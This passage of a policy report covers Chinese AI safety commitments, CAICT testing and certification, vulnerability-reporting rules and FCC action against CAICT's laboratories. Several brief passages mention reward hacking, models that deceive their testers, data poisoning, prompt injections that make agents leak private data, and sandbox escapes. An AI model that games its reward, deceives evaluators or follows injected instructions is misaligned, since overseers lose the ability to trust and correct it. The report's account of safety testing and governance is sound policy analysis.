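Qwen scored above Google's Gemini, and xAI's Grok scored below all three Chinese models, so the developer's country is a poor predictor of a model's score. The three Chinese models, Gemini and Grok all did worse on system and operational risks than on content, so a Chinese testing regime that concentrates on content cannot be the whole explanation.

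None of these scores can be compared directly with CAICT's, because the languages, prompts and marking differ. CAICT's safety score requires an answer to be accurate as well as appropriate, so a harmless mistake about history could lower it without violating AILuminate's standard. CAICT complains that the industry has no agreed methods or measures and that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

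A fair comparison would use the same version of each model, with the same filters, on matching categories such as self-harm, sexual content and violent crime. It would leave out political questions and count refusals in the same way. The evaluators could then check whether both tests ranked the models in roughly the same order, even if the percentages differed. Llama 2 would be a convenient starting point because foreign laboratories can download and run it, but CAICT would first have to disclose which of the eight anonymous scores is Llama 2's.

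## What Chinese companies promised in the AI Safety Commitments

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary text that CAICT drafted and released through AIIA. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) calls the commitments the strongest collective position on safety that Chinese AI companies had yet taken. The text has six clauses, is about 500 words long in English, and sets no penalty for breaking the commitments.

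### The six clauses

In the first clause, which covers management, each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a team to assess risks, and manage those risks from development through deployment. It also promises to set "realistic" baselines for safety risk and to take "appropriate" measures when it releases a model as open source. The English translation in the AGORA policy database, titled China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), defines neither word, so each company can decide what they mean. This matters most for open-source models, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

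In the second clause, companies commit to having each model red-teamed before they release or update it, meaning that specialists attack it to find its faults. For large models, the tests should focus on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Companies could also test whether a model would help with weapons, but the clause does not require this. It also does not require them to publish the results or hold back a model that does badly.

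Clauses three and four mostly apply ordinary cybersecurity to AI. Companies promise to detect data poisoning (the planting of bad material in training data), encrypt operational data, limit who can see it, and stop models from leaking it. They also promise to monitor their hardware and software, regularly try to break into their own systems, and have an incident plan that makes clear who is accountable. Neither clause mentions theft of a model's weights, although the same precautions would make such theft harder.

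In the fifth clause, companies promise to disclose their safety measures and explain a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits. They can tell the public about risks through model documentation or a service agreement, so a few general warnings in the terms of service might be enough.

In the sixth clause, the companies promise to research risks in new applications, especially agents and embodied AI. The clause names bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". The last of these is the closest the text comes to mentioning loss of human control, and the companies promise only to study it and share their findings.

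### Who signed and who did not

The first signatories include most of the best-known Chinese developers:

- internet, cloud and device companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, which is ByteDance's cloud business
- language-model start-ups: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- older AI companies: iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii and Fourth Paradigm
- a security company: 360
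- state-owned telecom operators: China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom

The AGORA translation lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a rendering of its registered name, so a search for "DeepSeek" will not find it. MiniMax appears as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything".

The list names legal entities, which may matter for large groups. For example, ByteDance's signatory is its cloud business, while its chatbot Doubao is a consumer product. A foreign party should ask ByteDance whether the promises cover the whole group.

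Five more companies had joined by July 2025, according to *Special Edition* (2025), Concordia AI's newsletter on that year's World AI Conference. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecom equipment maker ZTE. None is known mainly for building the most capable models, so the additions extended the pledge to devices and security more than to frontier development. The pledge still had 22 signatories in January 2026.

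The most notable absentees are Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and StepFun. Baichuan, whose model CAICT tested in the first round of its safety benchmark, is also missing. Their absence doesn't mean they don't care about safety. In July 2025, StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists that called for red lines on AI behaviour, which goes further than anything in the AIIA text.

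### The Shanghai version of July 2025

Yu Xiaohui, then president of CAICT and secretary-general of AIIA, released a new version of the commitments at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another government research institute. The new text, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), came out in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), but its preamble puts CAICT in charge of the work.

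The first five clauses stayed essentially the same. The sixth now includes a promise to assess how people could misuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios. The commitments don't define either term. At the same meeting, Yu warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, so CAICT may well have had these dangers in mind.

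But the revision also removed agents and embodied AI from the sixth clause, as Concordia AI points out, along with the phrase "uncontrollable elements". The new version is therefore stronger on misuse by people and weaker on AI systems that escape control, even though the wider debate at the conference covered both.

In a seventh clause, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety and to share experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The clause also covers public education and training to narrow the global gap in access to AI. For a foreign evaluator, the promise to share practices is the most useful one in either version, though it does not include access to a model or its test results.

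The preamble differs slightly between the two languages. It describes self-discipline as key to winning the trust of society in the Chinese version, and as a foundation for winning the trust of "the international community" in the English. The English version seems to have been written for foreign readers, and the Chinese one for the public and officials at home.

It is less clear which companies have accepted the new version. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. A reader objected in the comments that there was no second round to sign, only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it carried out the first set.

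CAICT's account gives the objection some support. In its January 2026 report, CAICT counted 22 signatories to the December 2024 text but said only that it led the release of the Shanghai version. The published Shanghai text also has no list of companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it has backed away from its promises, but it does mean that a foreign party should ask whether a signatory has accepted the seventh clause rather than assume it has.

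There is no public sign of a further revision in 2026. The headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter from May to October mention the third version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework and warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks, but no new company pledges. If there has been no revision, official documents now go further than the industry text on the subject that the Shanghai version dropped.

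### What the Seoul commitments add

The AI Safety Commitments are most naturally compared with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The 16 original signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although the organisers had approached others, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025).

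Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired AIIA's, because some of the wording is identical. Both include red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and an internal organisation for safety. They differ mainly in what a company does when a model turns out to be too dangerous.

| Subject | AIIA, December 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | "Realistic" baselines set by each company | Same | Thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable |
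| Model above the limit | No rule | No rule | Not to develop or deploy it if safeguards cannot reduce the risk enough |
| Publication | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks | Same | A safety framework that includes the thresholds |
| Deadline for publication | None in the text | None in the text | The Paris summit of February 2025 |
| Data and infrastructure | One clause on each | Same | Less detailed |
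| Open source | "Appropriate" measures | Same | No matching line |

The UK government explained at the time that the Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" that may include their governments. This leaves them a lot of freedom, but once a company publishes a threshold, outsiders can compare it with the company's later decisions.

Suppose a developer decides that none of its models may give a novice workable instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Under the Seoul commitments, it would have promised to publish that limit, test each model against it, add safeguards if a model came too close, and withhold the model if the safeguards were not enough. Under the AIIA text, the same developer could set a baseline that requires safe answers to 95 percent of the harmful questions on a list. A model could pass that test even if none of the questions were about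 viruses, and the developer would not have promised to withhold a model that failed.

Under the clause, baselines should fit a company's actual needs, which is a much easier test to meet than a limit based on how much harm a model could do. The Chinese word for baseline, *jixian*, usually suggests a minimum standard, though a company could choose a baseline as strict as a Seoul threshold.

Singer suggests that the Chinese text has no red lines because the government wants AI to help the economy and fears looking too strict after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. That is plausible, but red lines are not taboo in China. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, released at the same conference as CAICT's revised pledges, sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and several forms of loss of control. CAICT may have chosen a text acceptable to 17 quite different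 companies, including telecom operators that have little to do with frontier models.

In its 2026 report, CAICT also plays down the difference by summarising the Seoul commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release, leaving out the thresholds and the promise not to deploy. Yet the report's advice is closer to the Seoul commitments than the pledge is. It recommends that developers decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites as an example OpenAI's framework, under which, according to CAICT, OpenAI releases only models rated at medium risk or below.

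### Have the Seoul signatories done better?

Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit. The British government added new organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, days before the summit opened, and Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories that spring. That was some progress, but still far fewer than the 17 companies that had signed the domestic commitments.

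Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese company that signed at Seoul had fulfilled its commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. The institute could not tell how far two of the five had put theirs into practice. Where it judged a framework to be substantially in place, it relied on the company's answers to a survey.

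Companies can also weaken promises they have published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back" of its commitments to pause, which came with version 3.0 of its safety policy. Critics could identify the change because the policy was public, whereas a Chinese company could relax an unpublished baseline without outsiders noticing.

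The Seoul text is therefore the better one for a foreign evaluator to use with Zhipu, which signed both. The AIIA text is more promising with DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent, because the evaluator can point to their signatures on it.

### How CAICT follows up

After the companies signed, CAICT followed up with good questions that were more specific than the pledge. It asked them to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the promises, including how they had organised their safety teams and what datasets they used for safety evaluation. According to Concordia AI, CAICT also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk and referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frontier safety policies.

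In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA launched a website with 43 examples of practice from 18 companies, arranged under the commitments' six original clauses. The examples cover safety teams, risk management, baselines, red-teaming and emergency response. Concordia AI found them "relatively generic", with little detail about what any individual company does.

Only 18 companies contributed to that round, so at least four of the 22 signatories disclosed nothing. Some may have signed too late to take part. CAICT's 2026 report does not name them or mention any consequence for them, and Concordia AI notes that the commitments have no binding enforcement. There is no public record of AIIA removing a signatory or declaring that one had broken its commitments.

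A company might still hesitate to ignore CAICT, which advises the ministry, helps write standards and sells the evaluations that companies advertise. These roles give it more informal influence than most organisers of voluntary pledges have. CAICT could probably use that influence more easily to get a company to return a questionnaire than to delay a profitable model.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) examines AI companies' pledges to the US government. It concludes that companies should disclose how they meet such promises without being asked, and that outsiders should be able to verify the disclosures. CAICT has made a start on disclosure by collecting the examples, but outsiders cannot yet verify them.

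When CAICT released the Shanghai version, it promised to follow up through disclosure and testing. Six months later, its report still described testing as future work and suggested using controlled trials and cooperation with third parties to check whether companies' disclosures were true. ChinAI describes CAICT's 2026 safety assessments as tests for which companies register themselves. The results could help check the pledges, but there is no public sign that CAICT uses them this way.

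A modest improvement would be to publish a page for each signatory naming its safety leader, giving the date and scope of its latest red-team test, and linking to its risk baselines. CAICT already asked for much of this in March 2025. Companies could leave out details that would help an attacker, and readers would at least see which companies had not provided an item.

### Old duties in new words?

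Sceptics can argue that the pledges mostly repeat what Chinese law already requires. Companies must protect personal data and secure their networks, and a public generative AI service must pass a security assessment before launch. These duties cover much of clauses three and four and part of clause two.

According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), 10 of the 17 first signatories had input into the national standard behind CAC's compulsory test. Sample questions sold as a supplement to an earlier version of that standard test whether a model recognises that advocating human rights can threaten state power, or that negative foreign opinion of China can be a national security risk. A signatory could therefore truthfully report thousands of safety tests under clause two even if most of them tested for political content.

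But the pledge goes beyond the law in several places. The promise to manage risk throughout development and deployment has no exception for models outside CAC's filing rules, such as those a company uses only internally or offers only abroad. The promise to take precautions with open-source releases is also useful, because foreign users often run Chinese models on their own computers, where no Chinese filter applies.

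Evidence of what signatories have done since is mixed. CAICT's 2026 report gives several concrete examples, but does not say whether they are among the 43 on the website. China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI security risks. iFlytek audits its training platform's code and tries to break into the platform to find faults such as unauthorised access. Tencent has built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses. Ant Group's financial assistant has a "safety fence" that classifies what users want before the model answers.

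These are real safeguards, and they fit clauses one to four well. They are also what a careful company would do to protect its customers and business. The report relies mostly on foreign research for ways to catch models that deceive their testers.

More recent news relates more closely to frontier risk. Concordia AI's headlines from September and October 2026 include a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. A staged release is a reasonable example of the first clause because it gives a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model. It is harder to show that the pledge caused any of this, since Moonshot, which did not sign, has also limited the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

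The pledges may matter more as a preview of regulation. Singer notes that AIIA groups led by CAICT officials produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If this happens again, the promise to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios could become a requirement. A foreign company that builds on a Chinese model would then benefit from knowing how its supplier already interprets that promise.

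Foreigners can also cite the text as something a Chinese company has accepted in its own language. If an evaluator asks DeepSeek about its red-teaming, a question about a Chinese promise is politically easier to answer than a request to meet a foreign standard. The text also has some standing abroad, since the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mentions the 17 companies' commitments, according to China Daily.

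Questions about one model and one clause of the commitments at a time will get more specific answers than general questions. A foreign company or evaluator could ask who was responsible for the safety of a particular version, which red-team tests it went through before release, whether any of them covered biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what result would have delayed the release. If the model's weights are downloadable, they could also ask whether anyone tested it after removing the safeguards.

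The third question matters most because, to answer it, a company would have to turn its baseline into something like a Seoul threshold. A company may refuse to answer, and AIIA has no evident way to compel it. The evaluator can then cite the fifth clause, in which the company promised to disclose its safety measures, and ask which measures it is willing to describe in writing.

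## What foreign companies use the two bodies for

Foreign companies have mostly dealt with CAICT because they wanted to sell in China. Phone and network equipment makers have the longest record of contact, and Chinese operators of Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services have also sought certificates. Public evidence of contact over AI is much scarcer, and hardly any of it concerns safety.

### Phones and network equipment

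Phones, base stations and routers need a network access licence from MIIT before they can be connected to a Chinese public network or sold in China. Under the ministry's 2001 rules on network access, the manufacturer must submit either a test report from a ministry-authorised laboratory or a quality certificate from a certification body. MIIT amended the rules in 2014, and China Justice Observer's database of Chinese law lists them as still valid under the title *Administrative Measures for the Network Access of Telecommunications Equipment (2014)*.

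CAICT's laboratory, China Telecommunication Technology Labs (CTTL), tests equipment for the network access licence, and the Telecommunications Equipment Certification Center receives the applications. Jian Wang's (2018) training slides, *Introduction of Telecommunications Equipment Network Access License(NAL)*, place this centre under CAICT on the first page and under MIIT on the last. MIIT decides whether to issue the licence, but an applicant may well deal with CAICT staff before and after the test.

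The application consists of nine documents, all in Chinese:

- the application form
- the company's business licence
- an introduction to the company
- an introduction to the equipment
- the test report
- a quality-system certificate
- a radio approval, if the equipment transmits
- the overall technical design, with reports of trials
- anything else that other regulations require

A foreign manufacturer must appoint a Chinese agent to submit them, so its own engineers may have little direct contact with the centre.

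Wireless network equipment, equipment that links different networks, and products without a Chinese standard go through a longer review, with at least three months of trials on a real or simulated network. A panel of experts from telecom operators, universities, government and test laboratories then examines the design and the results. The operators are likely customers of the manufacturer, and perhaps of its rivals too, so it is useful to ask who will sit on the panel.

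In 2018, the centre had five days to accept a complete application and MIIT had 60 days to decide. Expert review could add up to 45 days. Approval could therefore take 110 days for a base station after its trials, and 65 days for an ordinary phone, which counts as a terminal. These limits may have changed since.

An approved manufacturer receives a three-year licence and the right to label its product. Under MIIT's specification for the newer label, the company may download the official logo and add the model name and a 21-character code, most of which the certification centre generates. The company must keep the product the same as the one it submitted. MIIT checks this, and its provincial branches inspect licence holders every year.

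The licence is only one of several approvals, and each covers different faults. Ling (2018), in *China’s Certification System for ICT Equipment*, and Fu (2010), in *Chinese Telecom Conformity Assessment & CTTL*, both presentations by CAICT staff, divide them roughly as follows:

| Approval | What it mainly covers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Network access licence | Functions, performance, connection to other networks, information security | Yes, for listed telecom equipment |
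| Radio type approval | Frequency, power and stray emissions | Yes, for radio transmitters |
| China Compulsory Certification | Electrical safety and electromagnetic interference | Yes, for listed products |
| CAICT's TLC certification | Cables, batteries, power supplies and similar products | No |

Even the voluntary certificate can be hard to avoid because, according to Ling, major telecom operators treat TLC certificates as a basic condition for bidding on their contracts. In 2004 MIIT's system moved 29 basic telecom products from compulsory licensing to product certification, so a legal requirement became closer to a commercial one. AI software suppliers could need certificates too if large Chinese buyers start to ask for CAICT's AI certificates.

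Foreign companies such as Motorola and Apple have gone through the licensing system. Fu illustrates the older label with Motorola's manufacturer code and a certificate from 2001. In September 2013 the certification centre's website showed a licence for an Apple handset that worked on China Mobile's network. iClarified's *Apple is Granted License Allowing iPhone to Launch on China Mobile's Network* (2013), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, calls it the last licence Apple needed to launch the iPhone on that network. But neither account names the laboratory that tested the phones, and CTTL was not the only one that could have tested them.

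The system covered about 1,800 manufacturers with 14,000 valid licences in October 2017, according to Jian Wang. CTTL had 600 employees at five sites in 2010 and test equipment worth 600 million yuan.

CTTL has also sold tests for markets outside China. *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology-CTTL Terminals*, its entry in the Wi-Fi Alliance industry group's list of laboratories, gives separate contacts for global and American customers. This appeals to manufacturers because one laboratory can prepare the same phone for several markets.

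All of this is for market access. According to CAICT's *Introduction to CTTL Terminal Labs*, the laboratory's tests include network security and the protection of user information. Both matter for a phone with an AI assistant, but a phone could pass these tests even if its assistant explains how to make a poison.

### American clouds with Chinese operators

Microsoft and Amazon do not run their own public clouds in mainland China. According to Caixin Global's *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* (2018), China largely forbids foreign ownership of domestic telecom services. Microsoft therefore supplies the software for Azure and Office 365, and a Chinese company, 21Vianet, operates the service. 21Vianet reported that the business had triple-digit growth in each of its first four years.

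Amazon has two such partners. Sinnet operates its Beijing region and NWCD its Ningxia region, according to Amazon Web Services.

These Chinese-run services have Trusted Cloud certificates. Trusted Cloud evaluates the quality of cloud services, and CAICT's role in it resembles its later role in Trustworthy AI. Microsoft's *China TCS* states that Azure operated by 21Vianet has passed the evaluation for a defined list of services. Amazon Web Services lists the certificate for both its Chinese regions, along with an assessment under China's graded cybersecurity scheme and several international standards.

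Microsoft and Tencent Cloud give different accounts of who created Trusted Cloud, and neither names CAICT as the founder. Microsoft credits a working group of the Open Source Cloud Alliance for Industry, under MIIT's guidance. Tencent Cloud's *Trusted Cloud Services Certification* (2018) credits the Data Center Alliance and a forum on cloud policy. It also lists three documents behind the programme: a framework for service agreements, an assessment method and a set of operating rules.

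21Vianet thought the certificate could reassure Chinese customers who liked Microsoft's software but worried about depending on a foreign supplier. Tang Tao, who ran technical operations for its Microsoft-based cloud business, spoke at the 2016 Trusted Cloud conference, and Huanqiu's article about the company calls the certificate crucial for cloud vendors that use international technology. The article is promotional, but the reasoning is plausible because a local operator with a local certificate looks much less foreign.

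The certificates apply to the Chinese-run services, so they are poor evidence about Azure or Amazon's cloud outside China. They also do not certify AI, so renting the cloud does not give an AI company a safety assessment of its own product.

The cloud companies' arrangement may be a more useful precedent for a foreign AI developer than the certificate itself. A Chinese operator can hold the licences, talk to CAICT and handle the paperwork while the foreign company supplies the technology. The developer must then decide what the operator may show a tester. An operator that has only an interface to the model cannot hand over the weights, but if it runs the model on its own machines, the developer needs a contract that covers the weights.

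### The few AI products

On 25 February 2025, CAICT announced a special test for AI glasses and the first report from it, on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. This is the clearest example of CAICT evaluating a foreign company's AI product. CAICT named the product but no client in the headline, and a laboratory can buy the glasses without asking Meta, so the announcement is weak evidence that Meta wanted the test or cooperated with it. The test could also have been mostly about the camera, battery and voice recognition.

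CAICT's earlier benchmark test of Meta's Llama 2 did concern AI safety, but CAICT could download that model and run it without Meta's help.

More recent certificates have gone to Chinese manufacturers. According to CAICT's certification news page, Xiaomi received a certificate on 19 October 2026 for an AI agent that works across its devices. In September, vivo received one for how its phones manage memory, and 28 Huawei cameras received a three-star network security label. Only the Xiaomi certificate is clearly about AI, and its name suggests that it tests how well the agent works across products.

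Few foreign developers, if any, appear to have publicly submitted a language model to CAICT for a safety evaluation. The simplest explanation is that a company that does not sell its model in China has little reason to pay for a Chinese certificate. A company that does sell there may see no need for anything beyond CAC's filing.

### What companies can gain from membership and standards work

Through testing, a foreign company comes into contact with a laboratory when its product is nearly finished. Joining AIIA or working on standards with CAICT's staff can bring contact much earlier. Early contact is probably a better commercial reason to engage than testing, at least for a company that expects to stay in China for years.

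Telecom equipment licensing shows why early contact matters. CAICT's slides describe a separate procedure for products whose technology has no Chinese standard. Officials consider how advanced the technology is, industrial policy, China's "national condition", security and competition between operators. The product may then receive a trial licence of less than a year, based on international, consortium or company standards. Once China issues its own standard, the manufacturer can apply for a normal licence.

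Suppose a foreign company sells a new kind of network device under a trial licence. If the Chinese standard follows the design the company already uses, getting the normal licence should be simple. If the standard follows a rival's design, the company may have to change its hardware within months or leave the market. A seat in the working group would give the company time to prepare for such a change, but would not guarantee a standard that matches its existing design.

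One way for foreign companies to get involved is through CCSA, the communications standards association. Fu counted about 160 members and 30 observers in 2010, and lists joint ventures among the participants. CCSA also publishes technical reports on technologies that are in demand but not mature enough for a standard. These reports can later become industry or national standards, so reading them is an easy way to see which standards may come next. A foreign company may want to ask whether observers can comment on drafts or only read them.

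Companies can also use AIIA's meetings to get close to officials and hear about draft rules, such as those on digital humans that its entertainment committee discussed. For a company without a large government affairs team in Beijing, attending one of these meetings may be more realistic than getting a meeting at CAC.

Contact with Chinese developers is also useful. At a workshop, a foreign company choosing a Chinese model to build on can talk to a supplier's engineers instead of its sales staff. It can ask, for example, how often the model changes and what the developer tests before each update.

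These benefits are hard to measure. Published accounts of AIIA and MIIT's AI standards committee do not include a case in which a foreign member changed an AI standard. A company could reasonably join one working group for a year, count how many drafts it saw before publication and how many of its comments changed a text, and leave if both numbers are low.

### The duty to report software flaws

Giving a product to a Chinese laboratory carries a particular risk if the test reveals a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. Under Chinese rules, a company doing business in the country must report a vulnerability in its products to MIIT within 48 hours of discovering it, usually before a fix exists. CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September.

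According to *Sleight of hand*, a report by Cary and Del Rosso (2023) for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, MIIT must share companies' vulnerability reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT runs its own vulnerability database, where its partners can see reports. These partners include Beijing Topsec, a military contractor, and a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. A flaw that a company reports for defensive reasons could therefore reach people whose job is to break into computers.

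In an interview with The Record, Cary compared the system to a hypothetical American one in which companies had to report flaws to the civilian cybersecurity agency, which then partnered with the CIA and NSA. American companies actually report flaws voluntarily.

CAICT is one of four bodies that help oversee MIIT's platform. In 2019 it hired two security companies to build parts of what became the platform. LegendSec was to produce a service for alerting users to incidents, and EverSec was to produce a method for checking vulnerabilities automatically and scoring their severity. CAICT's role is therefore more than nominal, although MIIT's cybersecurity bureau operates the platform.

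CAICT also oversees a committee for an MIIT pilot project on the security of connected vehicles. The project funded at least 61 research contracts, and Cary and Del Rosso think a laboratory at the security company Qi An Xin probably received money from six of them. Researchers from that laboratory have published attacks on vehicles, including foreign brands such as Tesla. Public research like this can help a manufacturer fix its cars, but under the 2021 rules MIIT also receives reports of the flaws.

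Cary and Del Rosso show that the route from MIIT to the intelligence service exists, which is worrying enough for a company deciding what to disclose, but they do not identify a flaw that was passed along it and then used in a Chinese attack. Their strongest evidence of misuse comes from a different database, which the Ministry of State Security runs itself. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws there while its hackers used them. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws and called the new rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data.

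The effect on public information is clearer. CNCERT's database published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Several foreign companies had joined MIIT's database for such systems and were submitting flaws in their own products. At least one told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports in return about flaws others had found, while reports from China had fallen sharply.

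When Cary and Del Rosso asked for comment, CNCERT referred them to its press-release website. They report no reply from CAICT or MIIT. A government does need early warning to protect its networks, and China might give that as a fuller answer, but it would not explain why an intelligence office needs access before the manufacturer has issued a fix.

Companies have reason to take the duty seriously. In November 2021, an Alibaba researcher found a severe flaw in Log4j and reported it to its maintainers. According to the Atlantic Council, MIIT then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. MIIT is unlikely to treat a much smaller foreign company more leniently.

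For an AI company, the main uncertainty is which faults count as vulnerabilities. A bug that lets an agent escape its sandbox and read a user's files looks like an ordinary software vulnerability, while a prompt that makes a chatbot write something offensive probably does not. Prompt injections that make an agent send private data to a stranger fall in between. A company should get Chinese legal advice on such cases before a test starts, because 48 hours is too little time to start seeking it.

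The company can also reduce the risk by testing the product first and fixing any flaws, though flaws it finds itself may fall under the same legal duty to report. The contract with CAICT should state who decides whether a finding is a vulnerability and how quickly the laboratory will tell the company. A confidentiality clause is still worth having, but it cannot cancel that duty.

### The American action against CAICT's laboratories

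The US government has its own worries about Chinese testers. Phones and other radio devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they go on sale in the United States, and manufacturers have them tested at laboratories the FCC recognises. In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against recognising laboratories controlled by a foreign adversary's government. A 10 percent stake is enough to count as control, and so is the power to direct a laboratory's important decisions, even if unused.

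CAICT's laboratories were among the first that the FCC targeted. In September 2025 the FCC named eleven laboratories that it considered state-owned or state-controlled, including CAICT itself, CTTL and the Chongqing Academy of Information and Communications, which shares CAICT's web domain. CAICT did not seek to renew its own recognition, according to *FCC Acts in Campaign Against 'Bad' Equipment Test Labs* (2025), by the American law firm Cooley. On 24 October the FCC opened formal proceedings against CTTL and the Chongqing Academy.

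CTTL had more to lose than the Chongqing laboratory, which had contributed to more than 170 approvals since 2018. The FCC had recognised CTTL since 2007, and CTTL's tests had contributed to thousands of approvals, including some for Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment the FCC later listed as a security risk.

The FCC withdrew CTTL's recognition on 12 February 2026, with immediate effect. According to the FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), CTTL argued that the action was political and discriminatory, that the laboratory followed the international standard for test laboratories, and that its work had never caused a security incident or a breach of a client's trust. It also warned of harm to trade and to American consumers. But it confirmed that the Chinese state wholly owns CAICT, and under the FCC's rules that ownership was enough to withdraw recognition.

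The order is therefore good evidence of who owns CAICT, but it offers little evidence of how CTTL behaves. The FCC did not find that the laboratory had leaked a design or falsified a result, so the decision is not proof of misconduct. By contrast, in another FCC case in 2026, a laboratory called SLG-CPC admitted submitting falsified reports.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chair, has a more general concern about test laboratories, which see confidential information about products, often months before launch. He warned that they could "even steal intellectual property", according to ChinaTechNews's *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). CTTL's clean record, if accurate, is reassuring about its past conduct. But a company with an unreleased AI device would also want to know who in the ministry could ask to see it, and that information isn't in an accreditation certificate.

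On 29 October 2026 the FCC went much further, voting to stop recognising all laboratories in China, including private ones, from 1 December 2028, because China does not give American laboratories equal treatment. Carr said that Chinese laboratories tested 82 percent of electronics in 2025, while laboratories in the United States tested about 4 percent. The Express Tribune's *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) also gives the 82 percent figure. Manufacturers will have to move a great deal of testing out of China in two years.

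China's commerce ministry demanded the next day that the FCC rescind the decision. According to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026), the ministry said that China had repeatedly proposed talks on recognising each other's tests and that the United States had responded negatively. The ministry also threatened "further necessary measures". Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs* (2026) reports that China had already taken countermeasures against earlier restrictions. A foreign company that depends on Chinese approvals should therefore watch for more.

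The FCC continues to remove individual laboratories. In November 2026 it withdrew recognition from SGS-CSTC Shenzhen because of a state-owned stake (D'Attaray, 2026, *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake*). Even a laboratory with a well-known international name can lose recognition if a Chinese state body owns enough of it.

CAICT's foreign clients can no longer use CTTL to produce new test data for American device approvals. CTTL can still test phones for the Chinese licence, so a manufacturer that used it for both markets now needs a second laboratory. The February order covers only the FCC's equipment programme and does not stop an American company from buying an AI or cloud evaluation from CAICT. Such a company should still check its other legal obligations, and its customers at home will probably ask why it gave its product to a laboratory that the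 FCC has excluded.

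## How foreign evaluators and safety organisations reach the two bodies

Foreign safety evaluators, unlike phone makers, want to compare test methods with CAICT, find out how Chinese models behave, and warn Chinese officials about dangers that could cross borders. Since early 2025 they have met CAICT staff in Paris, Shanghai and Beijing, mostly at events that other institutions organised. There is no public record of CAICT or AIIA running a safety test with a foreign evaluator.

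### Where CnAISDA came from

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sought to identify whom the British and American AI safety institutes should contact in China, which had no such institute. It compared government-linked bodies on technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. CAICT worked in all three areas, but the study recommended it only for evaluations. The study recommended the Shanghai AI Laboratory for research and evaluations as well as cooperation, and TC260 for standards. For cooperation it also suggested the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG).

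Chinese officials were by then debating whether to create an AI safety institute. The Biden administration was preparing the first meeting of an international network of such institutes, in San Francisco that November. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts had told China that it would need an institute to be considered for an invitation. Some Chinese experts pressed the government to set one up, and parts of the bureaucracy competed for control of it. China was not among the network's ten first members, which included the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, but individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

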